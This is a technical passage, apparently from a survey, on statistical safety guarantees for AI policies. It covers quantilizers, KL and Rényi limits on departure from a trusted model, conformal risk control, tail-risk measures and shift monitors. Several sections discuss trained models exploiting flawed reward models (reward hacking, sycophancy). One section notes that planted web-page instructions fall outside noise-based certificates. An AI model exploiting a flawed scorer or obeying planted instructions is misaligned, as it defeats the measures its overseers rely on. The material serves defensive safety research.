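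A bound on U also limits the probability of a low return. By Markov's inequality, the return is at or below r with probability at most exp(β(U − r)). If β = −0.6 and the certified utility is 10, the return under attack is at or below 5 with probability at most e⁻³, or about 5%. This limit is usually looser than one from bounding the quantile directly, but the same certificate gives a limit for every threshold r.

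Their proof assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. By Kumar's theorem, spreading the same total budget over the run can't produce a distribution outside the ball, so this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds.

Li and colleagues tested whether risk-averse training improves certificates. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they trained agents with different values of β and compared the certified bounds on their mean returns. The bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Cartpole and a machine-replacement task showed the same pattern. For the machine-replacement task, they explain that a risk-averse agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too risk-averse repairs so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

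### Attacks outside the bound

These certificates cover attackers who make small numerical changes to observations, but they don't cover an opponent in a game who behaves in ways the agent never saw in training, because the agent observes that opponent accurately.

They also don't fit most attacks on language-model agents, which read text. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page adds whole words, and one short sentence may be enough to change what the agent does. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words. A designer could add it to the numerical vectors that represent them, but replacing one word with another may change these vectors far more than any noise the model can tolerate.

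Li and colleagues note that *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* covers limits on how many entries an attacker alters. Such limits may still suit text poorly, because inserting a sentence near the start of a document moves every later word, and a position-by-position count could then treat nearly the whole document as altered.

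## Limiting departure from a policy known to be safe

A policy trained to maximize a flawed measure of reward can exploit the flaw as thoroughly as an attacker would. Suppose a company has a language model that answers medical questions acceptably and wants to improve it. Experts can check only a few hundred answers, so the company trains the model to give answers that an automatic scoring model rates highly. If the scoring model overrates a rare kind of bad answer, training will make that kind common. But the company still has the old model, whose behavior it knows, and can limit how much more often the new model gives any particular answer than the old one does.

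### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits departure from a trusted distribution by drawing at random from the best fraction q of its outputs, ranked by measured reward, instead of taking the single best one. With q = 10%, the company could draw 1,000 answers from the old model and use a random one of the 100 with the highest scores. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute MIRI, suggests a trusted distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them.

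Let D(a) be the trusted probability of output a, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps the best outputs, whose trusted probabilities add up to q, and divides each probability by q so that they add up to 1. All other outputs get zero. Therefore Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every output. If c(a) is the harm from output a, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

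A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Building the quantilizer doesn't require the harm function c, so the bound holds even for kinds of harm nobody has measured or thought of. Setting c to 1 for a bad event and 0 otherwise turns the bound into a chance constraint. For example, if the trusted model gives dangerous answers 0.1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time. This is the density-ratio rule with B = 1/q, except that the designer sets B instead of estimating it.

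The worst case can happen. If 10% of the old model's answers are harmful and those answers score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer gives only harmful answers.

No policy with the same measured reward has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If a policy makes some output t times as likely as it was under the safe policy, and that output causes all the harm, expected harm rises by a factor of t. The worst-case factor is therefore the largest density ratio between the two policies. Among policies whose ratio stays within 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest measured reward, because it gives the best outputs all the probability the limit allows. Best-of-N sampling also limits harm, since its ratio is at most N, but it achieves less measured reward under the same limit. The best of ten answers is on average at the 91st percentile of scores, while a 0.1-quantilizer's answers average the 95th.

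*When to use quantilization* warns that maximizing a weighted sum of measured reward and log-probability under the trusted distribution does not limit how much expected harm can rise. An agent with that objective tends to settle on a single output. If that output had a probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution, expected harm could rise a billionfold.

The proof requires that harm is never negative, so unmeasured benefits can't offset it. Suppose half of a trusted policy's outputs have unmeasured value +100 and half have −100, for an average of zero. If the bad half has the higher scores, a 0.5-quantilizer samples only from that half and averages −100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when unmeasured value can be unlimited in both directions, copying the trusted policy is the only option with any guarantee.

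Departures from the safe policy compound over repeated decisions. Choosing from the best tenth of actions separately at each of ten steps can make a whole run up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the safe policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequential tasks, under an independence assumption about costs, and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

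The experiments are small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid in which one tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while goal tiles were worth 0.9. A standard Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile. A quantilizing agent earned much more true reward, though with more variation.

Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the measured reward was how far it leaned. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the measured reward scored well on it but performed badly on the real task, where the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers clearly improved on plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where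 the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data came from 380 recorded games, so a 0.1-quantilizer had only 38 to learn from.

### Limits on the average change

Developers of language models usually limit departure differently, by maximizing the average score minus a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old model. This divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can be small even when the ratio is very large for a rare output.

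*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can greatly raise its average measured reward with only a small KL divergence from the old model. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the old model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average score is 2. A new policy raises the probability of a score above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 and otherwise copies the old model. Its average score is about 22, but its KL divergence from the old model is only 0.00015. If the old model's scores were exponentially distributed with mean 1, a policy with this divergence could raise the average to at most 1.02.

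The table compares this policy with a 0.1-quantilizer. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that gives large density ratios more weight as its order rises. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, and as the order goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

| Policy | KL divergence | Rényi, order 2 | Log of largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
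| Rare outputs made common | 0.00015 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

A KL limit of 1 would rule out the quantilizer, even though it can multiply harm by at most ten, but would allow a policy that makes some outputs ten million times as likely.

A KL limit still protects against frequent failures. The second policy departs from the old one about once in 100,000 outputs, so the probability of any bad event can hardly change. But if severity has no limit, average harm could still rise substantially, because the harm from those rare outputs might be as extreme as their scores. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for a milder result, in which the measured reward rises without limit while true quality ends up no better than the old model's.

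Quantilizing doesn't solve that problem. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that picks at random among outputs above a score threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, most of the highest scores are errors, so the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the original policy's average as the threshold rises. The limit on harm still holds, but a very small q gives no benefit. If errors are independent and light-tailed enough, both methods can keep raising true quality, provided that quality has no upper limit.

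The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model gave an ambiguous result on random text. They also searched directly for high-scoring text and found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340, so using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average score. However, the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and future reward measures may have heavier tails.

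Later work proposes penalties between the two extremes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the χ² divergence, which can be defined as the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the old policy. This divergence is about 100 for the rare-output policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward model's average error changes between the old policy and the new one by at most the square root of the χ² divergence times the standard deviation of the error under the old policy. With a divergence of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2, the change is at most 1. If the χ² divergence is small, a reward model that is accurate on the old policy's outputs therefore stays fairly accurate on the new one's.

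*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keep the possible rise in measured reward finite for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theory covers tails that fall like exp(−√t), but not the 1/t² tail in the example. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher-order penalties reduced score inflation and kept scores closer to true reward than the KL penalty did.

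### Finding the errors first

A company can also try to correct the scoring model before training against it. Experts can label a sample of the old policy's outputs, but this can miss errors on rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case with one good output and K bad ones. Suppose K = 100 and the old policy produces a bad output 0.1% of the time. The scoring model is right about the good output but gives each bad one +1 when its true value is −1. Its average error on the old policy's outputs is only 0.002. But training strong enough to multiply the odds of a bad output by 10,000 would make 91% of outputs bad.

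Suppose each label corrects the score of only the labeled output. By the paper's theorem, with probability at least 95%, more than half of the trained policy's outputs would still be bad even after 71,000 labels on the old policy's outputs. The paper's alternative, envelope sampling, draws each output for labeling in proportion to the highest probability it has under any policy that training might plausibly produce. About 1,500 labels are then enough to correct the score of every bad output with 95% probability.

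The method assumes that both the true reward and the corrected score lie within a known distance of the original score. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that this assumption typically can't be verified. In their experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the trained model still exploited the scoring model after corrections based on the old model's outputs, but did so less after corrections based on envelope samples.

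### Choosing the limit from data

A quantilizer needs someone to choose q. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, instead uses data to set how far a policy may depart from a safe one, so that the average of a measured loss stays within α. The method starts with the safe policy, an optimized policy whose safety is unknown, and records of the safe policy's outputs and their losses.

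For example, a laboratory's safe model might propose ordinary molecules 90% of the time, improved ones 9% of the time and ones that are impossible to make 1% of the time. The optimized model's figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. The loss is 1 for an impossible molecule and 0 otherwise, and α is 10%.

1. Clip the optimized policy. Each output gets the smaller of its optimized probability and β times its safe probability, and these numbers are then rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one the optimized policy.
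2. Estimate the loss of the clipped policy by giving each safe record an importance weight. Because the next output is unknown, add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.
3. Start with a small β and raise it step by step, repeating the estimate each time.
4. Stop when the estimate exceeds α, and keep the last β before that.
5. Draw an output from the optimized policy and accept it with probability β × safe probability / optimized probability, or with certainty if this is above 1. If it is rejected, draw again.

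| β | Ordinary | Improved | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 or less | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 60 or more | 10% | 30% | 60% |

With 1,000 records in the expected proportions, the estimate at β = 3 is 8.2%, of which 0.7 percentage points come from the imaginary record. The search stops just above β = 4, where 68% of the molecules are improved ones. With 100 records, the imaginary record has more weight, and the search stops near β = 1.1.

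Searching upwards guards against selection bias. The true loss may not rise steadily with β, so a search for the largest β that looks safe might skip over several that look unsafe and choose one whose loss is underestimated by chance. The upward search accepts a value of β only if every smaller value also passed.

The final step, rejection sampling, avoids computing the rescaling factor, which would require adding up probabilities over every possible sentence or molecule. At β = 4, the laboratory would accept every ordinary or improved molecule and about 7% of the impossible ones, without needing to know which type each molecule is. It would accept about 44% of draws overall. For β below 1, drawing from the safe policy and using a corresponding acceptance rule is more efficient.

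Clipping also limits unmeasured harm, but the limit is looser than β. At β = 4, the clipped probabilities add up to 0.44 before rescaling, so an output can become about nine times (4/0.44) as likely as it was under the safe policy. By the quantilizer argument, unmeasured harm can grow by the same factor. The limit α applies only to the measured loss.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the upward search without changing a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the fraction of remaining claims that were false. This loss can rise as the filter becomes stricter. For example, if the highest-scoring of three claims is false and the other two are true, removing the two true claims raises the loss from one third to 1. Over 25 random splits of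 the data, the search kept the average loss at or below every target tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

In the second experiment, a learner chose which data points to add to its training set. It preferred points where its predictions were most uncertain, but these were often infeasible under an artificial constraint. On three datasets, about a robot arm, aircraft wing sections and healthcare use, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the permitted α = 0.2 while prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the method.

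The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols. Artificial functions that imitate the structure of molecular design problems scored the sequences, and the researchers trained the model on the results after each round. Without the method's control, more than 80% of the model's sequences were soon infeasible. The method limited this rate while the scores still improved.

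Moderate control, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better designs than no control. Prinster and colleagues suggest that the controlled policy wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. The molecule example shows how this can happen, since clipping at β = 3 more than doubles the share of improved molecules compared with the optimized policy. But a limit above 0.6 allows most sequences to be infeasible. That may be acceptable when a failure wastes one evaluation, but the result is not evidence that control would preserve design quality at the limits people would set for serious harm.

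### What the guarantee covers

The theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, L − α) × s,

where L is the largest possible loss. The stability term s is the average relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 10%, L = 1 and s = 5%, the limit is 14.5%. If a few records with large weights determine where the search stops, s can be large. Clipping does ensure that a 1% change in β changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%, so a small shift in β can't cause a sudden change in behavior.

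Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over the calibration data and new cases. If many laboratories followed the procedure, half might have a loss of 2% and half a loss of 18%, and the average would still be 10%.

The theorem requires exact weights, which are easy to calculate only if all the records come from one fixed policy. After several rounds, the weights involve every order in which the records could have arrived, and twenty records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat the past policies as a single mixture and replace the largest possible weight with the largest found in a sample. The theorem doesn't cover the error from these approximations.

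The method requires that the starting policy's loss is within α, that the safe and optimized policies overlap, and that the mix of prompts stays the same. If users start asking harder questions, the company needs fresh calibration data.

### A limit that holds with high probability

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, by Guo, Prinster and colleagues, aims to ensure that the deployed policy's loss exceeds α with probability at most δ. In the example of many laboratories, at most a fraction δ of them could then have a loss above 10%.

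The method estimates the loss of each policy in a finite list of candidates, then adds a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate on the list with probability 1−δ. To find this margin, it multiplies each record's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, takes the largest resulting error among the candidates, and repeats this many times. A candidate is eligible if its estimate plus the margin is at most α. If no candidate is eligible, the method uses the safe policy. The bound holds for all candidates simultaneously, so choosing among the eligible ones needs no further correction.

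It also approximates the weights differently. The method takes a table of the probability that each round's policy gives to each record, rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1, and uses the last row as the weights. This takes little computation, but the result can differ from the exact weights. Suppose there are two records. The first policy gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The exact weights are 80% and 20%, while rescaling gives 67% and 33%. If the first record had a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0, the estimated loss would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Guo and colleagues report that the approximation error was small in their tests.

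The guarantee on expected loss holds for any number of records if the weights are exact, but the high-probability guarantee holds only in the limit as data accumulate. The high-probability guarantee also assumes that every policy gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability, which is plausible when a model chooses among a few options but much less so when it writes free text.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a set of safety questions that the model could refuse to answer. On all three tasks, it had the lowest loss of the methods compared, and they report that it kept the loss within the limit with the required probability. The test on safety questions used a sequence of policies fixed in advance, so it didn't include the feedback between data and policy that the method was designed to handle.

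A repeat of the medical filtering experiment used 1,000 random splits and δ = 20%. The upward search from Conformal Policy Control retained more true claims, but it exceeded the target loss on too many splits to meet the high-probability requirement. Learn Then Test, an older method, met the requirement but removed many more true claims. The new method also met it and was much less conservative than Learn Then Test.

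## Failures that the guarantees have in common

Every method described so far shares some problems that remain even after the designer has dealt with missing overlap, selection among candidates, the choice of radius, attackers and errors in the reward measure. A laboratory that keeps its policy's average loss within 10% will still use the policy repeatedly on new cases, so failures accumulate, and conditions may change without notice. The failures can also fall mainly on one group or exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

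### Repeated use

If a policy fails on 1% of days and the days are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. This matters most when a single failure would end the project. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that an agent that violates safety constraints may have to go offline, yet its guarantee covers only the average loss per round. An agent that fails in 10% of rounds, independently, has a better than even chance of failing within seven rounds.

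The expected number of failures is 3.65 a year whether or not the days are independent, but dependence changes how the failures cluster. At the extreme, a policy that fails either every day or never, as in the earlier example of uncertain models, has only a 1% chance of failing at all.

Conformal limits themselves make failures on different days dependent, because every day's limit relies on the same calibration data. Suppose the limit is the highest of 99 past scores, so that each new day's score exceeds it with probability 1%. A year passes without failure only if the highest of all 464 scores is among the 99 past ones, and the probability of that is 21%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 79%, compared with 97% if failures were independent. The expected number is still 3.65, so years with failures have more of them on average.

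The simplest way to control total risk is to divide a risk budget over time. To keep the chance of any failure in a year within 5%, a designer can allow each day a failure probability of 5%/365, or 0.0137%. This works however failures on different days depend on each other, and assuming independence would raise the allowance only to 0.0141%. However, certifying such a low daily rate with 95% confidence takes about 21,900 simulated days without a failure. Certifying the 5% yearly limit directly, with the same confidence, takes 59 simulated years without a failure. That is about as many days, and it needs no assumption about dependence within a year, provided that the simulator reproduces that dependence.

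The shares of permitted risk don't have to be equal. A policy that needs to take risks on only ten days of the year could take a 0.5% risk on each of them, if it can avoid all risk on the other days. This is the same idea as dividing permitted risk among possible next states in reinforcement learning.

If the policy has no end date, any fixed daily allowance eventually adds up to more than the budget, so the allowances must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within 5%. For example, the first year could get half the budget, the second a quarter, and so on, but the tenth year's allowance would then be only 0.005%. Most organizations would find it easier to renew a 5% budget every year, though this gives a 64% chance of at least one failure in 20 years if failures are independent across years.

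### Averages over cases

A 5% failure rate across a population can consist of a 50% rate in one tenth of it and no failures elsewhere. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. The paper calls a guarantee that holds on average over all patients marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given that patient's characteristics.

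Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution when characteristics vary continuously. People whose characteristics almost exactly match one patient's could respond quite differently from everyone else. If this group is small enough, the records almost certainly contain nobody from it, and the method computes the same limit as it would if the group responded normally. The limit therefore has to allow for any response for the guarantee to hold. Barber and colleagues restate the result for prediction intervals, whose average length must be infinite at almost every value of these characteristics. A lower limit on reward would have to be the worst possible reward at least 95% of the time.

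This explains a compromise in the work on diagnosis by Kiyani and colleagues. They start from the quantile of utility for each patient, but computing it requires the true probability of every diagnosis given the patient's data, so they settle for a certificate that is valid on average over patients. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) also starts from the impossibility result and pursues a weaker target.

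One compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one tenth of the population, the error rate there would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with the group guarantee can produce essentially shorter intervals on average. If outcomes are normally distributed and unrelated to the recorded characteristics, the intervals must be 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals. A conformal method also needs at least 199 past cases to produce a finite limit at 99.5% coverage, compared with 19 at 95%.

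Much stronger guarantees are possible if the analyst names the groups in advance. If the groups are separate, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, the analyst can calibrate a limit within each one. If they overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a limit for every large enough group that contains the patient and use the most cautious one. This guarantees the required coverage, on average, within each named group.

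How much wider the limits must be to protect groups depends on how rich the list of groups is. Suppose the list includes every group that a cutoff on some weighted sum of d characteristics could define. Barber and colleagues show that if d is more than twice the number of records, no method that meets a slightly stronger version of the guarantee improves on the 99.5% solution. If d is small enough, the limits come close to the best possible for intervals of this form. With 10,000 calibration records and groups of at least 10%, d has to be well below about 12, apart from a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Group guarantees therefore suit a short list of groups that people have reason to worry about, and a small unlisted group can still have a high failure rate.

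### Losses beyond the quantile

A quantile limit does not restrict the size of the worst losses, so a policy optimized under it may accept larger ones. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies investors who maximize expected utility while keeping their value at risk within a limit. It finds that these investors often take more risk than unrestricted ones and lose more when losses occur.

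In a small example of the mechanism, the economy will be good with probability 80%, bad with probability 16% and terrible with probability 4%. An investor with 100 can buy claims that each pay 1 in one of these states, at prices of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. With logarithmic utility, the investor does best by dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities. A regulator then requires a final wealth of at least 100 with probability 95%.

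| State | Probability | Wealth without the limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 200 | 143 |
| Bad | 16% | 40 | 100 |
| Terrible | 4% | 20 | 14 |

The investor must now spend 40 on protection in the bad state. The rule doesn't require protection in the terrible state, where it is most expensive relative to the state's probability, so the investor gets part of the money by spending less there. The chance of a loss falls from 20% to 4%, but the average loss when there is one rises from 64 to 86. Some people would accept that exchange, but a regulator concerned about bankruptcies in a terrible year would not.

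A learned policy can have the same incentive. Once a delivery robot with a cost limit of 25 has accumulated a cost of 30, its constraint doesn't penalize further cost, since final costs of 31 and 3,000 count as the same failure. If the robot can then get a slightly higher reward by incurring a huge extra cost, the optimal policy does so.

Every branch of a company can also meet a quantile limit that the company as a whole breaks. This is possible because value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that the risk of a combination can be greater than the sum of the separate risks, as in the earlier example of a stake split over two runs. If each of two independent branches has a 4% chance of a large loss, both meet a 5% limit, but the chance that at least one has such a loss is 7.8%. A company could therefore hide a risk by dividing it among subsidiaries.

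CVaR meets both objections because it is always subadditive and counts the size of losses in the tail. Basak and Shapiro also propose a limit based on expected loss to correct the incentive. But tail averages take more data to estimate than quantiles. For normally distributed rewards, estimating the 5% CVaR as precisely as the 5% quantile takes about 36% more runs. If the probability of a loss above t falls as 1/t³, CVaR takes about nine times as many runs as the quantile. If the probability falls as 1/t², the variance of losses is infinite and the usual standard errors no longer apply. A CVaR bound that holds for every distribution also requires a known worst reward, as in the robot tests.

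Another reply is to limit several quantiles at once, for example by allowing a moderate loss on 5% of runs, a large one on 1% and a disastrous one on 0.1%. If an engineer splits a 5% error allowance equally among the three limits, checking them takes about 80, 410 and 4,100 runs respectively, with no violations of the limit being checked. The same runs can be used for all three. The extra limits leave less room for extreme losses but don't remove the incentive, because the size of losses in the worst 0.1% of runs still doesn't count. Only a physical or contractual cap on losses, or an objective that counts their size, addresses that part of the tail.

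### Shift without warning

Conformal guarantees assume that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the damage when it isn't. Let R be the list of all scores, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new case trades places with recorded case i. The probability that the limit holds is then at least

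1 − α − Σ wᵢ × TV(R, Rⁱ),

where TV is the total variation distance. The analyst fixes the relative weights of the cases in advance, and the wᵢ are those weights rescaled so that, with the new case's own weight, they add up to 1. If the cases are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

The weights allow the analyst to rely more on recent cases. Suppose each case gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, and conditions changed abruptly 500 cases ago. The older cases then have less than 0.7% of the total weight, so the guarantee loses at most 0.7 percentage points. With equal weights and 1,000 records, it could lose about 50 points. But if the change happened only 100 cases ago, the bound on the loss is 37 points even with declining weights, and just after a change the bound is uninformative. Giving old cases less weight also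 restricts how small α can be. With these weights, the new case always has at least 1% of the total, so no finite limit exists for α below 1%.

The bound depends on the distance between the distributions of the old cases and the new one, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the shift. At the moment of decision, the analyst has at most one draw from the new distribution, and its outcome is still unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without the two densities. Barber and colleagues say that rough knowledge, such as knowing that conditions drift gradually, is often enough to choose sensible weights. But they note that no method can guarantee coverage if the new case is nothing like the old ones.

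*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) obtains generally tighter bounds by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Suppose an old sensor reports only even hundredths and its replacement only odd ones. Their readings never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, but the cumulative curves may be almost identical. The analyst still has to know or assume how large the gap is.

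Barber and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and most of the shortfall came in one long stretch when transfers were unusually variable. Giving older records less weight raised coverage to 89.0%. When the team shuffled the records, ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, which confirms that changes over time caused the shortfall. The team also used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict vote changes in the rest of the country for the 2020 US presidential election. Ordinary intervals covered only 74% of the counties outside that zone.

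### Monitors that raise an alarm

An organization can't rule out a shift in advance, but it can monitor for one. A conformal test martingale does this with simulated bets that conditions have changed. Wealth starts at 1, and each bet is on how a new score will rank against reference scores. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at a wealth of 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs. If a shift makes the bets return 10% a round, wealth grows from 1 to 20 in about 32 rounds.

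Such a monitor can also raise an alarm over harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested one on medical expenditure data in which the mix of people changed but the prediction intervals became more reliable. The standard martingale still raised an alarm. The paper's method reweights the calibration data to match the new mix and raises an alarm only if the reweighted scores still look wrong. It raised no alarm in this test. A second martingale, which uses only people's characteristics, helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If it detects no change when the main monitor raises an alarm, the way people respond has probably changed.

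With a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1%, their monitor took an average of 116, 173 and 190 observations to detect harmful changes in three datasets. A method that tracked the rate of prediction errors directly took 537, 803 and 603. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm may also mean that the weights are wrong. The monitor also needs the outcome of each case, which may take years to observe for a medical treatment.

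Liu, Prinster and Orabona (*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, 2026) monitor scores that can be computed without knowing outcomes, such as a classifier's uncertainty about an image. They compare each score with a fixed reference set, so cases from after a shift can't make later ones look normal. They subtract a small amount from each bet's return to allow for error in the reference set. If the reference set has a 5% chance of being unrepresentative, and the false-alarm limit with a representative set is 5%, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 9.75%.

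Earlier monitors of this type took longer to detect a shift after a long quiet period because they kept losing small bets and had to win the money back after the shift. Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial wealth among bettors who start at different rounds and keep their shares intact until then. The shares add up to 1, which preserves the false-alarm limit, but later bettors get smaller shares. The bettor who starts after 4,000 quiet rounds has a share of about 2.5 millionths, and would have to multiply it by eight million to trigger an alarm alone. At 30% growth per round, this takes 61 rounds, compared with 12 for a bettor with the full initial wealth. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the quiet period, and that no monitor with a lifetime false-alarm limit can avoid growth of this order.

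The method was tested on a stream of 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones, with 1,000 reference images and a false-alarm limit of 5%. The median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method that also used a fixed reference set. In a simulation where scores rose by one standard deviation after 4,000 rounds, the new method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 rounds. The proven limit on the average delay for a shift of that size is well over 10,000 rounds, so an organization would have to rely on measured delays.

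Delays can also be shorter if the organization accepts occasional false alarms. Prinster and colleagues tested a version that guarantees an average of at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm, instead of a lifetime limit on false alarms. Its average delays were between 102 and 156 observations.

Some monitors have no proven false-alarm rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a betting monitor to classifiers that screen for unsafe content, but doesn't prove that the bets stay fair when the monitor reuses the same reference set. It therefore reports only the false alarms measured on test streams without a shift, and those measurements don't cover deployments longer than the streams. At one setting, the monitor detected every shift for one family of classifiers but only 57–77% of shifts for another, whose scores varied more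 under normal conditions.

Even with a good monitor, some harm occurs before the alarm. If a shift increases the failure rate from 5% to 50%, a delay of 51 decisions means about 23 extra failures, and a delay of 245 means about 110. A monitor that checks only inputs can also miss concept drift, because the inputs may look the same. An alarm doesn't restore the guarantee, so the organization needs a fallback policy while it collects enough new cases to recalibrate.
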